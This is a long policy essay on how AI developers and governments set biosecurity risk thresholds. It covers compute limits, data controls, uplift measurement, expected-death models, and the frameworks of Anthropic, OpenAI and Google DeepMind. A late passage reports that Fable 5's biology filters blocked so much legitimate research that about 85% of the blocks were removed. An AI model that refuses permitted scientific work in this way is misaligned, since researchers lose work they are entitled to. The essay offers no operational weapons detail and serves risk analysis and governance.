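All of this takes expert time, and governments have looked for something easier to measure. The 2023 US executive order used training computation, and Peppin (2025) notes that it set a lower reporting limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for other AI models. Developers whose models exceeded the limit could still build and release them, but had to describe their development plans and how they would manage risks, including any work to detect dangerous capabilities and protect the model from theft.

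President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Halstead counted three models above the order's limit in 2024, and developers have since built more. No biological tool had reached the European Union's higher limit at the time of that count.

Halstead objected that computation hadn't been shown to predict danger in this field. The relationship is strong for language models, because developers build them in broadly similar ways and the larger ones tend to be better at almost everything. Biological tools do very different jobs, so a large model may predict something of no interest to an attacker, while a small one may be good at the task that worries biosecurity experts. A limit on computation would then burden the harmless tool and miss the dangerous one. Many biological tools also need little computing power, according to Zakaria,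 so lowering the limit enough to include them would also cover a great many harmless projects.

Halstead reasonably called the strength of the relationship an open question, since nobody had tested it properly. A computation limit can still help decide who should file a report, but it is a poor way to separate acceptable from unacceptable biological risk.

### Graded levels for training data

A newer proposal uses the training data as the proxy. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) proposed sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they expect each kind to contribute to capabilities of concern. The lowest level would contain the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. Controls would tighten at each level, up to a small top level for the data most closely connected with human pandemics. These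 levels don't correspond to the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

The controls would govern access without imposing a general ban. For particularly sensitive data, the group proposed secure research environments like those that already protect medical records. An approved scientist sends in a program to run on the data inside the secure system, and only results that have passed a check may leave. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there.

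The proposal fits the National Academies' finding better than a limit on computation does. If missing data is a main reason AI can't design a pandemic pathogen, then the creation of new data is a more direct warning sign than the amount of computation used. Some early experiments support this: models trained without certain kinds of pathogen data performed worse on related tasks. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general principle of data controls, though not this five-level scheme specifically, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

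Controls on data might also benefit open science by giving developers less reason to worry about releasing a model openly. If the most sensitive data are secure, outsiders would find it harder to add the missing abilities afterwards. But the controls burden researchers who need the data for vaccines and public health. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore wanted narrow definitions, and they would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

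The scheme focuses on new data that are not yet generally available to AI developers, and can do much less about data that are already public. It also assumes, as the group openly stated, that a model gains abilities closely related to the information in its training data. Some models already make useful biological predictions from simpler data than the group expected them to need. If large models can learn dangerous abilities from data in the unrestricted level, the boundaries between levels would be drawn in the wrong place, and the group accepted that it would have to revise them. It called for systematic experiments on how including or excluding particular data changes what a model can do, and regarded its current assignments of data to levels as hypotheses until the results are in.

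## How much help, and to whom

The danger of a capability depends on who uses it and what that person could do without it. A working virologist gains little from a chatbot that explains basic laboratory technique, but a beginner may gain a great deal. Anyone who defines a threshold as an amount of help therefore has to specify who receives the help and which tools they would otherwise have used.

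### Uplift and its baseline

Evaluators calculate uplift by taking the share of people who complete a task with an AI system and subtracting the share of similar people who complete it with only baseline tools. If 3% succeed with baseline tools and 9% with the AI system, the uplift is six percentage points. Some evaluators divide instead, and would report that success became three times as likely. The choice matters most when success is rare, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds less than one percentage point.

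Help, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, includes instruction, troubleshooting, and choosing and operating tools for the user. A person may therefore achieve more with an AI system without having learned anything.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 17% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model, and the evaluators have set a limit of ten percentage points above the baseline.

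| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Uplift from the new model | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet search | 2% | 15 points | Yes |
| Internet search | 5% | 12 points | Yes |
| Last year's AI models | 14% | 3 points | No |

According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), the language models then available to the public did not meaningfully increase the risk that somebody could plan and carry out a biological attack, compared with internet access alone. An American commission on biotechnology had reached a similar conclusion that January. Those findings apply to the models of the time, and today's are far more capable.

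Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) use the term *marginal risk* for the risk a model adds to a baseline, and *absolute risk* for the total. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, companies don't consistently specify whether they use a "pre-AI" baseline, which includes only the technology of about 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline, which also includes the riskiest models already available.

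A post-AI baseline suits a company deciding whether to release a particular model. If a rival's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks, withholding a second one prevents little harm. But the baseline rises with every release. Five models in a row could each add three percentage points and stay well below a ten-point limit, while together adding 15. Each company's limit would also depend on its least careful competitor. A pre-AI baseline avoids these problems because it stays fixed, but it doesn't measure how much difference a single release makes. A developer could reasonably report results against both baselines.

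### Whose success counts

Experts at a roundtable described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought it would be hard to govern AI and biology with the uniform rules that governments have used for weapons of mass destruction, because AI may help both beginners and experts.

Analysts usually sort possible attackers by training and money. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used a scale that begins with one to five people who have at most an undergraduate degree. The higher levels are individuals with relevant doctorates, groups with tens of specialists, and world-class teams, probably with state backing. Beginners have the most room to improve. A state programme already employs people who know the basics, so it would gain mainly from help with problems its own specialists can't solve.

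Under Righetti's assumptions about a hypothetical future AI system, the same system can be over a threshold for some people but not for others. Each percentage is the share of a group that could make a known virus in a laboratory.

| Group | Without the AI system | With it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 1% | 11% | 10 points | 11 |
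| Other people | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 |

With a limit of five percentage points, the system would exceed the threshold for the biologists and the graduates but not for other people. With a limit of a fivefold increase, it would exceed the threshold for the graduates and other people but not for the biologists. If the threshold is defined only as "significant help", the evaluator has to choose both the group and the measure.

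GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (Sudarshan and Hersman, August 2026) describes "gray zone" actors, who have benign or ambiguous intentions but handle dangerous materials outside normal safety procedures or at their margins. Examples include under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers. AI may increase their number and let them attempt more ambitious experiments, which could raise the total risk of accidents. Laboratory accidents are frequent but usually do less damage than the worst deliberate attacks.

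Ordinary uplift tests are poorly suited to these users because evaluators normally treat a completed task as the dangerous result, while a poorly equipped laboratory can also cause harm when an experiment goes wrong. Checking users' intentions would not prevent such accidents, since a well-meaning laboratory would pass. Sudarshan and Hersman would require some proof of biosafety, such as a certificate, before giving anyone access to models with sufficiently high-risk biological abilities. They presented this as a foundation for other defences and still wanted specific measures against deliberate attacks.

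### From a trial result to expected deaths

Even with an exact uplift figure, a government wouldn't know how worried to be. If a trial found that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points, the government would still have to work out how much more likely that makes an epidemic. Righetti tried to estimate this for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

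Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make a bigger difference to the outcome. Because the estimate leaves out states, larger organisations and other kinds of biological harm, Righetti suggested treating it as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such an AI system.

The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
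- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside it;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

In the main scenario, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the success rate of science graduates from 1% to 11%. An expert panel also finds that AI helps graduates produce satisfactory plans for an attack. Righetti assumed no new safeguards in order to find out how much safeguards would be worth.

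| | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

A yearly chance of 0.15% means about one such epidemic in 670 years, and 1.05% means about one in 95. The expected deaths are averages, since nobody would die in most years but millions might in a rare one. Righetti valued the additional 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure for the value of a life.

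Multiplying the model's central values doesn't give exactly these results. An epidemic causes about 2.5 million deaths in the model, and 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000. The headline figures come from 100,000 simulations that Righetti ran with different combinations of plausible values.

The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly able are graduates or people with less education, and Righetti assumed they are much less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

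The ten-point rise accounts for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the biologists' success rate, raise other people's tenfold, and make graduates and other people twice as likely to try because they would know that success had become easier. When Righetti raised only the graduates' success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure success rates but not willingness to try, so a threshold based on trial results alone could miss much of the danger.

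In a second scenario, AI or another technology also helps someone identify a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 because the epidemics are deadlier. The two scenarios match Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and worse harm. An official who looked only at the probability of an attack would hardly notice the worse harm.

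Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records to review the model and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Among the six experts alone, expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. The reviewers had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have biased their answers towards it.

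Righetti concluded that the risk in these scenarios would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction, and compared such safeguards to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

### Putting different thresholds on one scale

Companies describe their thresholds in different words, which makes it hard to tell whether one is stricter than another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating the wording into amounts of expected harm.

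The lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's only biological threshold, concern people with limited training or resources. The upper thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI concern experts, and Google DeepMind has published no equivalent. None of the three companies' thresholds covers a well-funded state programme developing a new weapon. In April 2026, Anthropic kept treating Claude Opus 4.7 as over its lower threshold, as a precaution, but judged it to be under the upper one.

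The next step is to estimate harm for each kind of attack:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The team would calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They would then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1, restricted access gets a lower number, and releasing the weights can get a higher one.

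Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 20 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success harms 5,000 people. The expected harm is 1,000 people a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to 3,000, an increase of 2,000. If restricted access cuts exposure to a quarter of what it would be under public release, the increase is 500. Two companies with very differently worded thresholds could use this calculation to compare how much additional harm each would tolerate.

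The team tried the method on cyberattacks, which leave far more data. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, the property-damage figure in California's SB 53, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They described these numbers as illustrative and noted that the California figure applies to a single incident, while their estimate totals a year of mostly small ones.

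For biology, they concluded that nobody can yet set a defensible minimum threshold this way. Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't observe how often people attempt them, how often attempts succeed or how much harm they do, so the team gave no numbers for attempts or harm. They also found no single test that covers the whole process, that several companies have accepted and that current models haven't already mastered.

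Analysts have described a possible future threshold. Experts would estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The threshold would be met if the 90th-percentile increase exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, so it would be enough for about one simulation in ten to exceed that ratio. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages that are hardest today.

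That condition follows from multiplying the chances of completing each stage. If a beginner has a 50% chance of completing one stage and a 1% chance of completing another, the chance of completing both is 0.5%. Perfect help with the easier stage raises it only to 1%. Large gains on written knowledge tests may therefore change the overall risk very little. Anterola and colleagues warned that this holds only as long as the hard stages stay hard, and thought automation was already making some of them easier.

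### What experts forecast in 2025

Others have asked experts directly for the overall probability. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh.

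The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then asked them to estimate it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%.

Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey ended, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

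The experts' 1.5% estimate doesn't isolate the effect of troubleshooting skill, so we can't conclude that the yearly risk has been 1.5% since April 2025. Experts who imagined such an AI system by early 2026 may have pictured rapid progress in many other abilities too, and included the danger from those in their answers. They may also have underestimated how well a model could do on a written test without being equally helpful in a laboratory. The error about dates is easier to interpret. People who knew the biology well expected the AI several years later than it arrived, so a threshold that relies on such forecasts could come too late.

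The median expert in the survey put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. A capability threshold therefore can't represent a fixed level of risk unless it also specifies which safeguards are in place.

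### How far to trust the numbers

The main objection to all these estimates is the lack of cases to check them against. Righetti cites a count in which biological terrorist attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and none of the attacks caused an epidemic. Waiting for more evidence would hardly help, because a decade without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is likely under either estimate. The chance is 98.5% if Righetti's baseline is right and 90% if the higher estimate is right.

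Intent is even harder to estimate than ability. Righetti's model uses rates such as three attempts a year for every ten million biologists with doctorates, but experts disagree about these rates. To estimate how long attackers would persist before giving up, Righetti drew on past terrorist plots and the forecasting survey, then checked the result against how long people keep to diets and gym memberships. This is a sensible approach given how little data is available.

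Multiplying uncertain numbers also widens the range of possible answers. In Righetti's main AI scenario, the 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% to about 13%, and the range for expected deaths is 1,200 to 305,000. The 0.15% figure equals the central estimate without AI. A government could use the same model to justify doing almost nothing or imposing severe restrictions, depending on which end of the range it chose.

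The two estimates are also not fully independent. Righetti helped write the Forecasting Research Institute survey and used its results as evidence for the model, so their agreement only weakly confirms either one. They also differ in scope, since the survey covered all human-caused epidemics above 100,000 deaths, while the model covered only lone attackers and started at 10,000 deaths.

Righetti replies that officials will have to make such judgements anyway, and that a simple model with visible assumptions lets critics see exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks graduates are less willing to attack than the model assumes can change that number in the public version and see how much the result moves. Researchers can also improve some inputs separately. For example, controlled trials can narrow the disagreement about laboratory success. Righetti considered the evidence strongest for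 the number of people with relevant training and for the severity of epidemics.

If Righetti has overstated everyone's willingness to attack by a factor of ten, the estimates with and without AI are both about ten times too high. AI would still raise the risk sevenfold, but the additional expected deaths would be about 1,200 a year instead of 12,000, which might put the same AI system below a threshold stated in deaths. The model is therefore more useful for comparing scenarios than for deciding whether a risk exceeds a fixed limit.

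The reply works for the inputs that researchers can measure, but not for the final probability. Anterola and colleagues say that expert surveys can refine the estimates, but nothing can validate them against attacks that have never happened. Intent may be a partial exception, since Righetti thought national security agencies might hold private data on it. A government with such data could correct one of the weakest numbers in the model, which an AI company could not do from public evidence.

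## The thresholds AI companies wrote, and how they applied them

AI companies must decide whether to release each new model long before anyone can determine how much it changes the chance of an epidemic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore described their thresholds in words, and their own staff judge whether a model has reached them. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly treated models as having crossed a threshold without being sure they had.

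### Five thresholds compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical risk. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law uses much lower thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both biological and chemical risk.

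Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one comparable level, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Whose ability rises | To do what | Compared with |
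|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works without people | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process for a regulated or new biological one | No date given |
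| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No date given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Design and use a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | The company's reference scenarios, with no date given |

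The High and CB-1 thresholds cover almost the same people but require different amounts of help. To reach High, a model must enable a novice to create the threat. To cross CB-1, it must "significantly help" people both make and use a weapon. A model that helped a science graduate do much of the work but not finish it might therefore cross CB-1 without reaching High. A model that helped only with making the weapon might reach High without crossing CB-1. Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, so it is more like a risk threshold than the others are, and it could in principle depend on how many people would try to cause that harm.

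The upper levels differ more. OpenAI's Critical level depends on whether an expert could do something new with the model's help, while Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether a competent team could manage without an expert it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and the specialists it lacks might number in the hundreds worldwide. A model that made those few specialists far more productive but was little use to anyone else could be Critical without coming near CB-2.

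OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can complete the whole process through connected equipment "without human intervention". An evaluator couldn't detect this capability by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, because it doesn't raise any user's own ability.

The dates in the last column affect how strict the thresholds are. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so everything a modern chatbot adds counts towards High. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 already includes the chatbots of that year. Both dates are fixed, so rivals' releases don't raise either baseline. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

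None of the five thresholds includes a number for the amount of help. They use the words "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", so whoever applies them has to judge whether a model meets them. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination.

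The companies keep these thresholds separate from their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers compliance, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise addresses the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 in a separate document. A model found to be below CB-2 could therefore still pose a catastrophic risk under state law.

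### Precautionary designation

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests chosen beforehand and called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. Under the new policy, staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold.

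The 2024 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring the company to add stronger protections unless it could show that the model didn't need them. With fixed tests, a model counts as below the threshold until it reaches a certain score.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold, which was an earlier version of CB-1. But the model's knowledge of the subject had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every previous model. It therefore applied its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous biological content and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day.

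OpenAI reached a similar position that summer. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* forecast that the company's upcoming models would reach High. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology and chemistry. It acknowledged in the system card, the safety document published with the release, that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called the decision precautionary and made the same decision about GPT-5 in August.

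These are *precautionary designations*, in which a developer treats a model as over a threshold because it can't rule that out. The reasoning is sound when protections cost much less than the harm they might prevent. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm that protections would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the protections, they are worth having when

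*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters cost $50 million a year, including lost usefulness, and would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year if the model is over the threshold. The filters are then worthwhile once the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 10%, so a company that waited for definitive evidence would add them far too late.

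Outsiders can learn little about the model from this designation, however. It means only that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so the model could be just below it or well above it. The label also tends to stay in place as models improve. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 in May 2025 and still applied it to the far more capable Opus 4.7 in April 2026, so the public couldn't tell from the label alone how much had changed.

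Google DeepMind's framework includes early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a capability threshold. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such an alert is more informative than a statement that a model has not reached the threshold, but someone still has to decide how far below the threshold to set it.

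### Anthropic's third version

By early 2026, Anthropic considered the uncertainty a problem for its whole policy. It wrote in its explanation of version 3 that February that capability levels set beforehand had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

Anthropic used biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial that the company supported also left the level of risk unclear.

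Anthropic had planned to add its own safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, then use the evidence to argue that everyone should do the same, hoping to persuade governments and other companies to act. A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold can reasonably add safeguards as a precaution, but that uncertainty is much less persuasive to a government that is reluctant to regulate. Anthropic acknowledged that its internal uncertainty had produced "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

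Version 3 of Anthropic's policy keeps both biological thresholds but puts less weight on a yes-or-no answer about whether a model has crossed them. The thresholds now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, beside a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors decide. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't. The policy also no longer sets fixed controls for each future level. At CB-1, for example, it says a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it.

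This is more flexible, and in one respect more sensible, because the developer has to consider safeguards as well as the model's abilities. But it makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic conceded that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggested that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains after safeguards.

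### A new wording for CB-2

Anthropic has changed its threshold for the most serious biological risk twice. In March 2025 it covered AI that could substantially increase the ability of moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. From February 2026 it covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons.

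In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it made the May change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a reasonable argument for the change. Almost any good AI system gives a well-funded team of scientists some help, because it speeds up reading, coding and planning in every field. Under the February wording, Anthropic would have had to decide when such ordinary help became significant. Under the new wording, it has to decide whether the model removes a specific obstacle, the shortage of world-leading specialists. If that shortage is what holds such teams back, faster help with everything else would change the overall danger much less.

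Anthropic's new threshold is also easier to reach in one respect. It requires potential consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, whereas the February wording required damage far beyond COVID-19's.

The strongest evidence that the change mattered comes from Anthropic's account of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explained the new wording. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report also said that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new CB-2. The first half of that statement is very close to the wording Anthropic had just replaced. It is not certain that the same models would have crossed the February version, which had a higher harm requirement, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to place them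 below it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, objected that the new version is narrower because it considers only whether AI can substitute for scarce expertise. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the other ways AI could contribute. He also doubted Anthropic's assumption that AI makes little difference to well-resourced groups working on known weapons. Such groups might succeed without help, but making the work much easier would still matter.

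Mowshowitz's broader complaint was about how companies treat their own rules. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, even when it technically hasn't. He would allow a company to relax a rule when it has good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

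The timing gives this concern some weight, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, two weeks after the new wording took effect. That doesn't show that the company changed the wording to fit the models, and a company has a legitimate reason to rewrite a threshold if testing a new model reveals that it is badly written. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made the change for that reason or because it was convenient, and a single phrase of explanation doesn't help them much.

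### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic offered Fable 5, a model closely related to Mythos 5, for general use with stricter safeguards. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, the company concluded in the models' system card that both met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2, and introduced protections for both kinds of risk anyway.

The CB-1 finding was firmer than the one for Opus 4 a year earlier, when Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For CB-2, the company relied heavily on how well the models performed when experts used them. Its evidence on biology in general included realistic biological tasks, comparisons with expert performance, uplift trials and the impressions of specialists. Anthropic emphasised that the models were weak at producing original ideas and at judging which of many possible approaches was worth pursuing.

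Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He thought the evidence in the system card looked like a good deal of uplift, and that one half of Anthropic had played it down while the other half took the danger very seriously and severely restricted everything biological. He also questioned how much strategic judgement mattered, since a team might lack a specific piece of knowledge rather than direction.

On a more charitable reading of the mismatch, the company could consistently conclude that the evidence did not show the models could replace a leading specialist, and still decide that the remaining doubt justified protections. By the reasoning behind precautionary designation, a small probability that the models were over CB-2 would be enough to justify filters, because the possible harm is so large.

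If a company applies similar protections whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, a finding that it has crossed changes what the public is told more than what users can do. gentic.news argued that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases companies towards finding that a model has not crossed, because they treat unclear evidence as a "no". It proposed intermediate warning levels so that unclear evidence would lead to more caution. Google DeepMind's alerts are an example of this approach.

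The protections also blocked legitimate scientific work. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Blocking 85% fewer requests doesn't mean that protection against dangerous ones fell by 85%. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the original filters caused a lot of inconvenience relative to the danger they prevented.

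Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why the boundary is hard to draw. Research on harmful substances can lead to medicines, as when scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Harmful projects can also resemble ordinary research, and US intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic wanted to keep the new risks from arriving before the scientific benefits.

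### OpenAI and the Critical level

In August 2026, OpenAI extended precautionary designation to its highest level, Critical, but for cybersecurity, not biology. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company based the decision on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, and published it a day after making it.

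The case matters for biology because the same framework governs both fields, and because a Critical finding restricts the company much more than a High one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them. *C* in the earlier formula is therefore far larger. If a pause costs $5 billion instead of $50 million, and the harm it might prevent is $20 billion, the probability of that harm would have to exceed 25% to justify the pause. Being unable to rule out the harm would no longer be enough on its own.

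A novel pandemic could cause far more than $20 billion in harm, which would lower the required probability again. The calculation shows only that a company has stronger reasons to demand good evidence when the response is expensive. Good evidence is also harder to get in biology, because evaluators can't safely test an attack the way they can test a software attack on an isolated computer system.

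### How Anthropic estimated the remaining risk

In its August report, Anthropic also tried to quantify the danger from novel weapons. It described a catastrophe as requiring three unlikely events: a well-resourced group tries to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, the group succeeds, and somebody uses the weapon or accidentally releases it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance of a serious attempt at 1–10% for each threat actor, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance of use or release at 5–20% per decade.

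Multiplying the three ranges puts the risk from a single threat actor between one in 200,000 (1% × 1% × 5%) and one in 500 (10% × 10% × 20%) per decade. Anthropic's overall range, one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, is ten times as high at both ends, which is consistent with about ten such actors.

The top of the range is therefore 400 times the bottom, and even the bottom depends on guesses about intentions. Mowshowitz thought the estimated chance of an attempt was too low if the actors include large states that believe they could succeed, because so many have had such programmes. He thought the estimate for accidental release was much too low. He also distrusted the general method, because an analyst can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

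Anthropic treated even a small probability as serious, noting that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It rated the overall biological risk from its models as low but not negligible. Mowshowitz, despite his objections, considered that rating reasonable for the time being.

### Eleven months without filters

The same report disclosed that one of the protections Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 had never covered all its users. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block biological weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with and rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled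 attackers described in CB-1.

When Anthropic discovered the problem, it used another Claude model to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

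Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more worried that similar gaps might exist. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, because the earlier report had not covered these platforms.

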